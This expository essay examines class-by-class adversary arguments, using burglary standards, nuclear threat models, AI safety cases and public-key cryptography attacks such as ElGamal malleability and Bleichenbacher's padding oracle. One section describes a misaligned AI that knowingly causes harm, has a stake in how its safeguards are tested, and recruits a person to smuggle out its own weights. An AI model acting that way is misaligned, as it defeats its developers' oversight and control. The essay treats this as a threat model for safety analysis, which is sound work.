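# Safety Arguments That Rule Out Adversary Capability Classes One at a Time

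## The form of the argument and what it assumes

A common argument that a system is safe from deliberate harm sorts its possible attackers into classes by what they can do, then shows for each class that none of its members can cause the harm. Cryptographers argue this way about ciphers, security planners about buildings and power stations, and AI developers about the people who might misuse a model or about the model itself. An attacker, usually called an adversary, is whoever or whatever might cause the harm on purpose. A capability class is a set of adversaries who share certain limits on their knowledge, access, skill, money, time or computing power. A threat model is the written statement of which adversaries the designer considers and what they can do.

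A shop owner considers three kinds of thief who might break into a locked stockroom: one with only a screwdriver, one who also has a crowbar, and one who has both of these and an angle grinder. A tester attacks the door with each set of tools and fails each time to get through before a guard would arrive. The owner concludes that the stock is safe.

The conclusion may be right, but the three tests do not establish it. A thief could pick the lock or come through the roof. *EN 1627:2021* (2021), the European standard for burglar-resistant doors and windows, likewise does not directly cover attacks on locks with picking tools and does not apply to walls or roofs. Two thieves could also work together, one delaying the guard while the other cuts.

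### Three premises

Let S be the system, H the harm, and P(a) the probability that adversary a, doing the best it can, causes H to S in a stated setting and period. Let C1 to Cn be the adversary classes, and let p be the highest value of P(a) the designer will tolerate for any one adversary. The argument has three premises.

1. Coverage: every adversary that matters belongs to at least one of C1, …, Cn.
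2. Exclusion: for each class Ci, P(a) ≤ p for every a in Ci.
3. Joint validity: all the exclusions concern the same S and H under the same conditions, and adversaries acting together count as one adversary, which itself belongs to some class.

Therefore, no relevant adversary, acting alone or with others, has more than a probability p of causing the harm. This follows trivially from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one of them.

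The words "that matters" in Coverage allow some adversaries to be left off the list. The shop owner, for example, leaves off armies without testing the door against one. Some adversaries have to be left out, since no system can withstand an omnipotent adversary and a defence is correct only relative to its threat model, as *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) notes of software security. But leaving an adversary out is a decision about scope, and it needs its own justification, which the tests don't provide.

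Ruling out a class of adversaries is a claim about every member of that class, including those nobody has encountered. If a tester with a crowbar fails to break in, that is evidence about one person's attempt. Concluding that no thief with a crowbar could break in requires a further argument about how skilled the tester was.

Joint validity is the premise people most easily forget to state. Suppose the crowbar test assumed a guard ten minutes away and the grinder test assumed a guard in the building. Both results could be true, and a burglar with a grinder could still get into the shop as it actually runs at night. Designers have two remedies for adversaries who cooperate. The first is to merge them. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payments protocol for AI agents, gives colluding actors their combined capabilities and a shared goal, with no separate class for collusion.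 The second is to add the joint attack to the list, as US nuclear regulation does in its "design basis threat", the description of the attackers a plant must be able to repel. That description, in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, includes several groups attacking through several entry points, knowledgeable help from inside, and a vehicle bomb timed to coincide with an assault. Regulators only expanded the assumed ability of attackers to operate as more than one team in 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

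### What to settle before drawing any class

The premises have no definite meaning until someone specifies S, H, p, the period and the setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out this groundwork for AI. The developer first describes all the models, other software and people to be deployed, then names concrete unacceptable outcomes, then justifies the assumptions about the deployment setting. These steps come before any assessment of what the system could do. The table compares these items with those in the stockroom example, which uses invented figures.

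| Item | The stockroom | An AI deployment, following Clymer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System | Stock, door, lock, walls, roof, alarm | AI models, other software, and the people who run and review them |
| Harm and its size | Theft of goods worth over €10,000 | A catastrophe of stated severity, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths |
| Tolerated probability | 0.1% | For example 0.1%, and lower for worse outcomes |
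| Period | One year | A fixed deployment window, with reassessment before any extension |
| Setting | Closing time to opening, alarm on, guard ten minutes away | The users, online services and physical infrastructure the system deals with |

The right boundary for the system is less obvious than it looks. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes two ways to get it wrong. If the designer draws the boundary too tightly, the argument leaves out some risks, just as an owner who treats the door as the whole system never has to think about the roof. A boundary that is too wide makes the designer answer for things outside anyone's control.

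The tolerated probability is easy to misread because the exclusion premise limits each adversary separately, while the figure in Clymer and colleagues' definition applies to the whole deployment over its whole window. If a thousand adversaries each have a 0.1% chance of success, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Limiting each adversary's chance to one in a million would be enough to keep the total under 0.1%. An argument is therefore incomplete if it doesn't specify whether its probability applies to each adversary or to the whole deployment, since the two can differ several hundredfold.

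### Nested classes and listed classes

Each of the three thieves can do everything the one before can do, and more. Classes ordered this way are nested, written C1 ⊆ C2 ⊆ … ⊆ Cn, so a bound that holds for every member of Cn also holds for every member of the smaller classes. Ruling out the thief with the grinder therefore rules out the other two. Analysts of security protocols rely on another form of this property, that assuming more trust can never make a security goal fail, as Mittal and Thakkar note in *Trust a Few* (2026).

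The European door standard uses a ranking of this sort. *Testing services for burglary resistance*, from the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), which tests doors against the standard, describes the burglar behind each of six resistance classes. The burglar in the lowest class kicks and shoulders the door and carries small tools. The burglar in the second class uses screwdrivers and wedges, in the third a crowbar, in the fourth an axe and a battery drill, and in the fifth power tools, including an angle grinder with a disc of up to 125 mm. The burglar in the highest class uses a splitting maul and a grinder with a 230 mm disc.

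Testing the lower rungs of a ladder is useful when the top rung is beyond what the system can resist or would cost too much to test. A small shop, for example, probably cannot afford a door that holds against a 230 mm grinder. A result for the crowbar is then the strongest one available, and it shows that the remaining threat is thieves with better tools. If the top class can be excluded at an acceptable cost, results for the lower ones add nothing to the conclusion.

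A test against the strongest adversary covers the weaker classes only if the tester looked for the best of all the methods available to that adversary, including those that weaker adversaries could use. In BFH, the lower classes of burglar avoid noise, and the highest do not worry about it. A tester who goes straight for the grinder and sets off an alarm within a minute has shown nothing about a quiet attack with a screwdriver, although the thief with the grinder could make that attack too.

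If the third thief is replaced with a cleaner who has copied the key but has no crowbar, neither class contains the other, because the thief with the crowbar has no key. The classes then form an unordered list, and each needs its own exclusion. The case where the cleaner lends the key to the thief also needs its own exclusion.

LPS 1175, another standard for physical security, replaced its single scale of ratings with a grid in January 2019. The old ratings ran from SR1 to SR8, with the attack time and the tool kit increasing together. Security Magazine's *The Thinking Behind Recent Changes in LPS 1175* explains why this fitted buildings badly. A remote building at risk of petty theft needs at least five minutes' resistance, because help is slow to arrive, but it doesn't need to withstand a sledgehammer and a grinder. An expensive city shop has to expect grinders, though it may need only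 two minutes. Issue 8 of the standard therefore rates tools and time separately. As CGT Security's *LPS 1175 Issue 8* explains, a letter from A to H stands for the tool kit and the number of attackers, and a number stands for one of six delay times, from 1 to 20 minutes. That makes 48 possible ratings. Each of the eight old ratings has an equivalent in the grid; SR3, for instance, is now C5, and SR4 is D10.

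Parts of the grid are still nested. A door that holds for ten minutes against kit D also holds for three minutes against kit D and for ten against kit B. But a door might stop an attacker with kit B and ten minutes without stopping one with kit D and three minutes, or the reverse. The old ladder left out such pairs by assuming that better tools come with more time. Any ladder that combines several kinds of capability into one scale makes a similar assumption, which is worth identifying.

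Listed classes raise a further difficulty when one adversary fits several of them. *From Models to Services* (2026), which covers the security of AI models that customers reach over a network, has six overlapping classes based on access. One is the user who can only send queries, and another is the supply-chain attacker who controls such things as training data. Someone could plant a hidden trigger in the data and later send the query that sets it off. If each class description states the most a member can do, this person exceeds both and belongs to neither, so the classes don't cover every adversary. If it states the least a member can do, the person belongs to both, and a test that gave attackers only query access has not ruled out the whole query class. Anyone making the argument has to state which reading they use.

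### Safety cases

In industries where failure can kill, an argument of this kind is usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They stress that engineers maintain a safety case from the start of design until the system is taken out of service. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a common three-part structure. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence establishes facts, and the argument is the rule that links the two.

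The class-by-class argument easily fits this layout. The top claim is that no adversary causes H with probability above p. Each class has its own claim below that, supported by its own evidence. The lower claims together establish the top one only if coverage and joint validity hold, so these are also claims that need support. It is easy to leave out the argument linking evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The equivalent in the stockroom example would be to cite the tester's report for the claim that no thief can get in, without explaining how the report supports it.

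AI developers have adopted the term with some caution. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Part of the difficulty, according to Lee and colleagues, is that traditional cases depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do after they have trained it. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases mostly focus on the point of release, and that a system then counts as safe because its developer could not find a problem with it. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash.

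Long observes that safety assurance usually deals with harm from intended use and leaves adversarial use aside. Feakins and colleagues add that safety cases and security cases developed as separate fields despite efforts to join them. Industry's long record of safety cases therefore mostly concerns accidents, and it supports an argument about attackers less than readers might expect from the shared name.

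### Why an adversary who adapts is harder than a random failure

If one of the stockroom door's two hundred welds is bad, a trolley that bumps into welds at random will hit the bad one once in two hundred times, but a thief who has learned from the fitter which weld is bad will find it every time. Ordinary reliability testing measures the average failure rate, which is almost no help in predicting how often the thief will succeed.

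Unlike storms or metal fatigue, an attacker can respond to a risk assessment. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes several cases in which the attacker's knowledge undermines the defender's estimates. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker understands the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they look too hard. The attacker therefore chooses the third, and the attacks ranked most likely have a probability of zero. In another case, the attacker adopts whichever attack the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, so a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

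Secrecy does not solve the problem. Brown and Cox give an attacker two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with 60%. A success against an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 at one target, or to 200,000 at both. A defender using a conventional analysis expects plan B and puts all the protection there. But suppose the attacker can research plan B in advance and learn for certain whether it will work. The attacker then goes ahead with B with probability 0.6 and turns to A with probability 0.4. Guarding B alone saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the protection saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

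Exclusion has to measure P(a) for the adversary, including what it can learn before choosing a plan, and the success rate of a single attack technique is not a substitute. In the same example, a tester who tried the plans one at a time would report success rates of 30% and 60%, but the attacker who can do the research succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. If the limit were 65%, each plan would pass on its own, but the adversary would exceed it.

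Ezell and colleagues, whom Brown and Cox are answering, did not accept that the difference is fundamental. They held that every probability depends on the assessor's current knowledge, for terrorists as much as for earthquakes. Brown and Cox grant that this reasoning looks sound for a single decision-maker and that a defender could model what the attacker may learn, but they object to leaving that modelling out. When the defender cannot know what the attacker will learn, they recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across all the probabilities the attacker might come to hold.

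Ruling out a class of adversaries covers every member's best attempt, so the defender does not need to guess which attack is coming. However, someone has to find the best attack or prove a limit on it, and neither can be done by sampling typical behaviour.

### A person as the adversary, or the AI system

For AI, the argument can be used for misuse or misalignment, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes by who has the bad intent. In misuse, a user deliberately has the system do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper treats mistakes as a separate category. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line without knowing that the line needed maintenance. Nobody intends that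 harm, so there are no adversaries to sort into classes, and ordinary testing should work about as well as it does for human error.

When the adversary is a person, the classes describe that person's skills, money and access. The AI model is part of the system under attack, but the attacker can also use it as a tool, so part of the argument is establishing how much it adds to what the attacker could do without it. When the adversary is the AI system, the developer can test the model's capabilities directly, and may be able to show that it lacks one it would need (an inability argument). The developer also decides much of the setting, such as which files and networks the model can reach, so Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security the idea of treating the model as an untrusted insider. However, the model may have an interest in the test's result, whereas a human attacker is not normally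 present when the safeguards are tested.

Both uses of the argument can apply to a single attack. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. A developer with separate arguments about misusers and the model could soundly rule out each acting alone without ruling out the two acting together. Shah and colleagues expect defences against misuse and misalignment to provide most of the protection in such cases, and leave defences specific to the combination for later research. Clymer and colleagues include a separate step for interactions. Once each part of a deployment has passed on its own, the developer must look for harms that the parts could cause together.

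## How cryptography defines and orders its adversaries

Cryptographers try to rule out a whole class of adversaries by proof, without relying on any one tester's attempt, so they must define the class exactly. The definition specifies the adversary's goal, its access to the system, and a limit on its resources, such as computing time. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) treats goals and forms of access as separate choices and defines each notion of security by pairing one goal with one form of access. The definition leaves the adversary's strategy open. *On the Semantic Security of NTRU* (Peet-Pare, 2025) separates the type of attack from the attacker's strategy because a designer should assume nothing about the strategy.

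Public-key encryption gives the clearest examples. The receiver publishes a public key, which anyone can use to turn a message (the plaintext) into a ciphertext, and keeps a secret key, which turns ciphertexts back into messages. Protocols with several participants need further distinctions, such as between a semi-honest party, which follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, and a malicious party, which breaks them.

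### The indistinguishability game

Defining what counts as breaking a cipher is harder than it looks, and Peet-Pare considers several definitions. If it meant only finding the secret key, a scheme that sends messages unchanged would be secure, since nobody learns the key from it. If it meant only recovering the whole message, a scheme that reveals 90% of every message would be secure. Peet-Pare settles on requiring that the adversary be unable to compute anything about the message from its ciphertext.

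Cryptographers turn this into a game with one bit at stake.

1. A challenger, the neutral party who runs the game, generates a pair of keys and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, x0 and x1.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to get a bit b, encrypts xb, and gives the adversary the result, called the challenge ciphertext.
4. The adversary guesses b.

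The messages must be equally long because encryption does not hide length. The score is the adversary's advantage:

Advantage = 2 × Pr[the guess is right] − 1

An adversary that guesses at random has an advantage of 0, one that is right three times in four has 0.5, and one that is always right has 1. A scheme has indistinguishability, or IND, if every adversary within the resource limit has an advantage close to 0.

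The game deliberately favors the adversary, who picks both messages and only has to work out which one was encrypted. A scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way loses, because the adversary can encrypt x0 with the public key and compare the result with the ciphertext it received. Encryption therefore has to use fresh random numbers each time. Bagherzandi, Mohajeri and Salmasizadeh, in *Relations between semantic security and indistinguishability*, call the goal of the game rather artificial. But they prove that, for each of the three standard forms of access, a scheme meets this goal exactly when no adversary can extract partial information about a message.

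### Three forms of access

In a chosen-plaintext attack (CPA), the adversary can get the encryption of any message it likes. With public-key encryption, it can encrypt the messages itself using the public key. Koshiba, in *Security Notions for Quantum Public-Key Cryptography*, points out that an attacker described as seeing only ciphertexts is then no weaker than a CPA attacker, so the two descriptions define the same class. The classes differ when sender and receiver share a single secret key, because the attacker then needs someone else to encrypt its messages.

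In a non-adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack (CCA1), the adversary can also submit ciphertexts to a decryption service, called an oracle, and receive their decryptions, but only until it sees the challenge. Cryptographers nickname this a lunchtime attack, after an intruder who uses the decryption machine while its owner is out.

In an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack (CCA2), the adversary can still query the decryption oracle after seeing the challenge ciphertext. It may submit any ciphertext except the challenge itself, because decrypting that would immediately reveal the answer.

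These classes are nested. A CPA adversary is a CCA1 adversary that never uses the oracle, and a CCA1 adversary is a CCA2 adversary that stops using it early. For a fixed goal, a scheme that resists CCA2 therefore also resists the other two attacks.

### One scheme, two attackers

The 1984 ElGamal scheme shows how much these differences matter. Everyone knows a prime p and a number g, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by p. The receiver picks a secret key x and publishes X = g^x. To send a message M, the sender picks a random number y and computes Y = g^y and a mask K = X^y. The ciphertext is the pair (Y, K × M). The receiver computes Y^x, which equals K because both are g^(xy), and divides K × M by it to recover M.

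With p = 23 and g = 4, the powers of 4 leave eleven different remainders when divided by 23, and messages come from that set. If the secret key is 3, the public key is 4³ = 64, which leaves 18. Suppose the message is 3 and the sender's random number is 2. Then Y is 4² = 16, and the mask is 18² = 324, which leaves 2. The sender multiplies the message by the mask to get 6, so the ciphertext is (16, 6). The receiver computes 16³ = 4096, which also leaves 2, and divides 6 by 2 to get 3.

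A CPA attacker sees 18, 16 and 6 and needs to find the mask. The numbers here are small enough for it to try all eleven possible secret keys. That search becomes infeasible when the prime is hundreds of digits long, and there is no known efficient way for an ordinary computer to find the mask in a well-chosen set of numbers.

A CCA2 attacker can recover the message without knowing the mask. It doubles the second number of the challenge and submits (16, 12), which the rules allow because this ciphertext differs from the challenge. The oracle divides 12 by the mask and returns 6, which the attacker halves to get 3, the original message. Boldyreva's course slides, *Public-key encryption*, give the general version, which multiplies by g instead of 2. It works in every group of numbers where ElGamal can be set up, uses one decryption query and has an advantage of 1.

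The successful attacker did one doubling and one halving, so it needed no more computing power than the one that failed. A longer key would not have stopped the attack. The attackers differ only in whether somebody will decrypt a message for them, yet the scheme can resist CPA and still be completely broken by CCA2.

### Bleichenbacher's attack

Designers could reasonably have doubted that anyone would run a server that decrypts whatever strangers send it and returns the result, since such a server could keep nothing secret. *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption* describes a general view that models with active attackers were a theoretical matter. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Laboratories showed that an attack can succeed with much less than a full decryption from the server.

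Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* examines how SSL, the protocol that then secured web connections, used RSA. A browser chose a random secret, packed it into a block with a fixed layout, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it. The block contained the bytes 00 and 02, at least eight non-zero bytes of padding, a zero byte and the secret, in that order. If the decrypted block did not fit this layout, the server sent an error message and closed the connection. Anyone who sent the server a ciphertext therefore learned one bit, namely whether the decrypted block had the right format.

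An RSA ciphertext is the remainder when the message, raised to a public power e, is divided by a public number n. An attacker who has recorded the ciphertext of an unknown message m can multiply it by s^e, for any number s, to get a valid encryption of m × s. This is the same kind of alteration that doubled the ElGamal message. If the server accepts the altered ciphertext, the attacker learns that dividing m × s by n leaves a remainder beginning with 00 02, which confines m to certain intervals. Each further acceptance narrows the intervals until only one value is left.

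Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack needs about 2^20 (roughly a million) ciphertexts for a 1024-bit key. Nearly all of them are used to find the first few that are accepted, each of which takes about 360,000 attempts. The attacker can then use earlier results to choose each new attempt, which has a good chance of halving the remaining range of possible plaintexts. In tests with 512-bit and 1024-bit keys, the attack needed between 300,000 and 2 million ciphertexts.

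Those tests used an oracle Bleichenbacher had written, so they did not show that a real server would respond the same way. Hal Finney examined three SSL servers to find out. One checked only the format. Another made further checks but sent different error messages for different failures, so an attacker could still identify the format error. The third leaked no such information. Three servers are too few to estimate how common the fault was, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that no attacker has a certain kind of access.

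The protocol also demanded strong proof of identity from the browser later in the exchange, but by then the attacker had its answer and could drop the connection. Bleichenbacher recommended checking a message's integrity immediately after decryption and using schemes that resist chosen-ciphertext attack. He noted that even identical error messages might not be enough if the server takes longer to reject some messages than others, a timing difference that is one kind of side channel.

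In the general argument's terms, the coverage premise had failed. A threat model limited to CPA assumes that no outsider can get any information out of the secret key's owner. Analyzing the cipher cannot check that assumption, because it concerns how servers behave. Toorani (2016), in *Security Protocols in a Nutshell*, concludes that proofs are useless if the model does not allow attacks that can happen in practice. "Useless" is too strong for a scheme whose users give nothing away, but the designer of a general-purpose cipher cannot know who will use it or how. Bellare and colleagues give a related reason for taking CCA2 seriously. They admit that it looks odd to give an adversary a decryption oracle and forbid the one query it cares about, but they point out that key exchange protocols produce this situation.

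### A partial order

The ElGamal attack worked because the attacker could turn one ciphertext into another whose message was related to the first. Bellare and colleagues treat resistance to this as a separate goal, non-malleability (NM). The adversary receives a challenge ciphertext and wins if, more often than chance, it produces a different ciphertext whose message has some meaningful relation to the hidden one. It does not need to learn either message. For example, a bidder who could turn a rival's encrypted bid of x into a bid of x + 1 could outbid the rival without knowing x.

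Pairing each of two goals with each of three forms of access gives six notions of security. For every pair of notions, Bellare and colleagues either prove that one implies the other or construct a scheme that meets one but not the other.

Non-malleability implies indistinguishability under each form of access. If an adversary B can tell encryptions of x0 and x1 apart, a second adversary A can run B on the challenge, flip every bit of the message B guesses was encrypted, and encrypt the result. Whenever B is right, A has produced a ciphertext related to the challenge. The proof also shows that B's advantage is at most twice A's.

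Indistinguishability implies non-malleability only under CCA2. A CCA2 adversary can use the decryption oracle to decrypt any ciphertext it produces, so being able to produce related ciphertexts gives it no extra power. The two goals are therefore equivalent under CCA2, and a scheme that has indistinguishability at that level meets all six notions.

In one pair lower down, indistinguishability under CCA1 and non-malleability under CPA, neither notion implies the other. The first does not imply the second because any scheme with indistinguishability under CCA1 can be made malleable without losing that property. The modified scheme's ciphertext has two parts, an encryption of the message and an encryption of the same message with every bit flipped, and the receiver decrypts only the first. Anyone can swap the parts to produce an encryption of the flipped message, so the scheme is malleable even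 for an attacker with no oracle. The swap does not help a CCA1 attacker read the challenge, because the attacker can no longer request decryptions once the challenge arrives. Bellare and colleagues prove that the second does not imply the first by constructing a scheme that is non-malleable under CPA but fails against an attacker that can request decryptions before receiving the challenge.

The six notions therefore form a partial order, like the grid of tools and times in the LPS 1175 standard. Which of the two incomparable schemes is more secure depends on whether the threat is tampering or a lunchtime attack.

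Phan and Pointcheval (2004), in *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, found that levels of adversary access do not form a single ranking, even for one security goal. They count the decryption queries an adversary makes before the challenge separately from those it makes after. In general, no number of queries of one kind can replace a single query of the other, even though only the later queries can be based on the challenge.

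One of their schemes withstands every attacker limited to early decryption queries and every attacker limited to late ones, but fails against an attacker who can make both. Early queries reveal a special message, and late queries let the attacker test whether a given ciphertext contains that message. An attacker gains nothing from the message or the test alone. A designer who had ruled out each class separately would therefore have been wrong to call the scheme safe against decryption queries.

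### Proof by reduction

Cryptographers can't try every algorithm an adversary might use, so they prove that any successful adversary could be used to solve a mathematical problem they believe is hard. This kind of proof is called a reduction, and the argument above that turned B into A is a small example.

ElGamal relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) problem. Given g^x, g^y and a third number, the solver must tell whether the third number is g^(xy) or a random element of the same set. The reduction has four steps.

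1. Take a DDH puzzle (X, Y, Z) and give X to the ElGamal adversary as the public key.
2. When the adversary names two messages, toss a coin to choose one of them, M.
3. Give the adversary (Y, Z × M) as the challenge.
4. If the adversary guesses the coin correctly, answer that Z is g^(xy). Otherwise answer that Z is random.

If Z is g^(xy), the challenge is an ElGamal ciphertext, and the adversary is right as often as it would be in the real game. If Z is random, then Z × M is equally likely to be any element, whatever M is, so the adversary is right exactly half the time. So if an adversary does better than chance against ElGamal, the solver that runs it does better than chance at DDH. The adversary's advantage in the game is at most twice the solver's advantage, which is the gap between how often the solver answers "g^(xy)" in the two cases. The solver takes hardly any longer than the adversary.

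The result holds for every CPA adversary, assuming that DDH is hard, that the attacker has only the access the game allows, and that the software follows the algorithm and picks its random numbers properly. Some proofs also replace a real component with an idealised one, such as a perfectly random function that all parties can consult.

The hardness assumption depends on the choice of group, which is easy to get wrong. If g is 5 instead of 4 in the example, its powers include all 22 non-zero remainders, half of which are squares modulo 23. An attacker can tell from the public key and the ciphertext whether the hidden message is a square, so it wins every time by submitting one message that is a square and one that is not. Boldyreva's slides give this attack for any prime. The scheme and the attacker's access are unchanged, but DDH is easy in the larger set, so the reduction no longer shows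 that the scheme is secure.

Sometimes no reduction is known. ElGamal resists CPA if DDH is hard, and it falls to CCA2, but for decades cryptographers could not say whether it resists CCA1. In *New Limits of Provable Security and Applications to ElGamal Encryption*, Schäge proves that a very broad class of reductions cannot prove that it does. Given such a reduction, Schäge builds a program that interacts with it as a successful attacker would. When the reduction issues its challenge, the program disguises the ciphertext, rewinds the reduction to an earlier point, submits the disguised version as an ordinary decryption query, and removes the disguise from the answer. The reduction cannot distinguish this program from a real attacker, so the two together would solve the supposedly hard problem with no attacker involved. If the problem is hard, then, no such reduction exists.

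The result covers reductions that use the attacker as a black box, and hard problems whose definition allows fewer queries than the CCA1 game. It does not provide a lunchtime attack on ElGamal, so someone who needs to rule out CCA1 attackers has neither a proof nor a break, and would do better to choose another scheme. Boldyreva names the Cramer–Shoup scheme, which resembles ElGamal but needs more computation. It has a proof of resistance to CCA2 if DDH is hard and its hash function meets a standard requirement.

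### Concrete bounds

A concrete security statement quantifies both the adversary class and the result. Phan and Pointcheval call a scheme (t, ε)-secure if no adversary that runs for time t has an advantage above ε, and they add the limits i and j when the adversary may ask for decryptions. This expresses the exclusion premise mathematically. The class contains every algorithm within the stated time and number of queries, and ε replaces the tolerated probability p. Unlike p, advantage measures success beyond guessing, so an adversary with an advantage of 0.01 wins the game 50.5% of the time.

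A reduction turns such numbers for the hard problem into numbers for the scheme. Suppose nobody can solve DDH with an advantage above 2^−40 in 2^80 steps. Then, by the argument above, nobody can win the CPA game against ElGamal with an advantage above 2^−39 in slightly fewer steps. This reduction loses a factor of two, which hardly matters, but some reductions lose much more. If one lost a factor of a million, or about 2^20, the same assumption would guarantee only that the advantage is at most 2^−20.

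### Which boundaries are principled

Much of the theory uses growth rates instead of specific numbers. An adversary is efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in the key length k, such as k² or 5k³, and a scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has negligible advantage. A quantity is negligible if, for every fixed c, it is below 1/k^c once k is large enough.

Polynomial time is a natural boundary for proofs. If a polynomial-time algorithm calls another one a polynomial number of times, the combination still runs in polynomial time, so reductions can be chained. The class also stays the same across ordinary kinds of computers.

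The distinction between polynomial and exponential time, however, implies nothing about a key of fixed length. For a key of length k, an attack that takes k^10 steps is polynomial and one that takes 2^(k/50) is exponential, so the theory counts only the first as efficient. At k = 1000, the polynomial attack takes 10^30 steps, which is out of reach, while the exponential one takes 2^20, about a million, which a laptop finishes in moments. The exponential attack becomes slower only for keys several times longer, so anyone choosing a key length needs a concrete bound.

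Peet-Pare remarks that one could choose a different level of power for the adversary, and researchers do. Koshiba models attackers as families of circuits, with a separate circuit for each key length, which makes them slightly stronger than a single program that has to handle all lengths. Koshiba chooses this model to simplify the discussion, rather than to reflect who might attack.

The boundaries between forms of access have mixed origins. CCA2 has a good claim to be principled, since it allows every decryption query except the challenge ciphertext itself, which would make the game pointless. CCA1 has a weaker claim because, according to Phan and Pointcheval, the researchers who introduced it around 1990 removed the decryption oracle after the challenge only because they could not make their proof work otherwise. Phan and Pointcheval think it more realistic to consider an attacker who starts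 asking for decryptions only after noticing that a particular ciphertext matters, a class that the standard list leaves out.

Limits on access have a practical advantage over limits on computing power, because the defender can enforce some access limits. For example, a server's owner can make a million-query attack impractical by capping the number of failed connections, but cannot control how many computers the attacker rents.

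### Quantum computers and quantum queries

An attacker with a large quantum computer would need only the public key to break ElGamal. As Peet-Pare explains, an algorithm that Peter Shor found in 1994 solves the mathematical problem that protects the secret key. Against other ciphers, a quantum computer helps an attacker much more with one kind of access than with another.

The Even–Mansour cipher is a simple case. Sender and receiver share two secret keys, k1 and k2, each n bits long. There is also a public permutation P, a fixed scrambling of n-bit blocks that anyone can compute in either direction. To encrypt a block x, the sender combines it with k1, applies P, and combines the result with k2:

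E(x) = P(x ⊕ k1) ⊕ k2

*Post-Quantum Security of the Even-Mansour Cipher* (Alagic, Bai and colleagues, 2021) summarises how many queries an ordinary attacker needs to break the cipher. If the attacker makes q_E queries to the keyed cipher and q_P to the permutation, q_E × q_P must be about 2^n, which comes to 2^(n/2) queries of each kind if it divides them equally. The result places no limit on the attacker's computing time.

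The attacker can now define f(x) = E(x) ⊕ P(x). Replacing x with x ⊕ k1 swaps the two terms that involve P and leaves the value of f unchanged, so f repeats with period k1. An ordinary computer can find the period only by hitting on two inputs with the same output by chance. A quantum computer can evaluate f on a superposition, a single quantum state that combines all the inputs, and use Simon's algorithm. Each run gives an equation that the bits of k1 satisfy, and about n runs are enough to solve for all of k1. *Breaking Symmetric Cryptosystems using Quantum Period Finding* (2016) adds that for any fixed P, either Simon's algorithm recovers k1 or a non-quantum attack can already tell the cipher from a random permutation, so choosing P more carefully does not make the cipher secure.

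Köhler, Murauer and colleagues (2026), in *Simon's Algorithm for the Even-Mansour Cipher on Quantum Hardware*, ran the attack on an IBM quantum processor for blocks of three and four bits. In 100,000 runs of the three-bit case, the four outcomes that the theory predicts each appeared about 20,000 times, and the other four, which came from hardware errors, each appeared about 4,500 times. The common outcomes implied that the first and last bits of k1 were 0, so k1 was 010. For five-bit blocks, the circuit-design software ran out of memory on a machine with 3.9 terabytes.

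Anyone could find a three-bit key by trying all eight possibilities, so the experiment demonstrates the method but doesn't threaten any real cipher. The researchers also had to build the encryption, including the secret key, into their own quantum circuit. Köhler and colleagues say an attacker would not have this access in practice. The reason, as Alagic and colleagues explain, is that evaluating a function on a superposition requires either its complete circuit or an interface that accepts quantum states. Everyone has the circuit for P, but only the key's owners have the one for E, and they have no reason to offer anything except an ordinary interface, even if they own a quantum computer.

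The realistic quantum attacker can therefore make quantum queries to P but only ordinary ones to E. The table shows roughly how many queries each attacker needs for a 128-bit block.

| Queries to the keyed cipher E | Queries to the public permutation P | Number needed of each |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 2^64 |
| Ordinary | Quantum | 2^43 |
| Quantum | Quantum | About 150 |

A quantum computer reduces the work by a factor of about two million. Giving the same computer quantum access to the keyed cipher reduces it by a further factor of more than 50 billion. Someone who sorted attackers only by hardware would put the last two rows in one class, and would have to call the cipher either broken or safe for both.

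Until 2021, nobody had ruled out a much faster attack by the realistic attacker. *Quantum Attacks without Superposition Queries* (2020) had shown how to adapt Simon's algorithm to ordinary queries, at a cost of about 2^(n/3), but that says only what one method achieves. Alagic and colleagues proved the corresponding limit. For a random permutation P, the attacker's advantage in telling the cipher from a random permutation is at most

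10 × 2^(−n/2) × (q_E√q_P + q_P√q_E)

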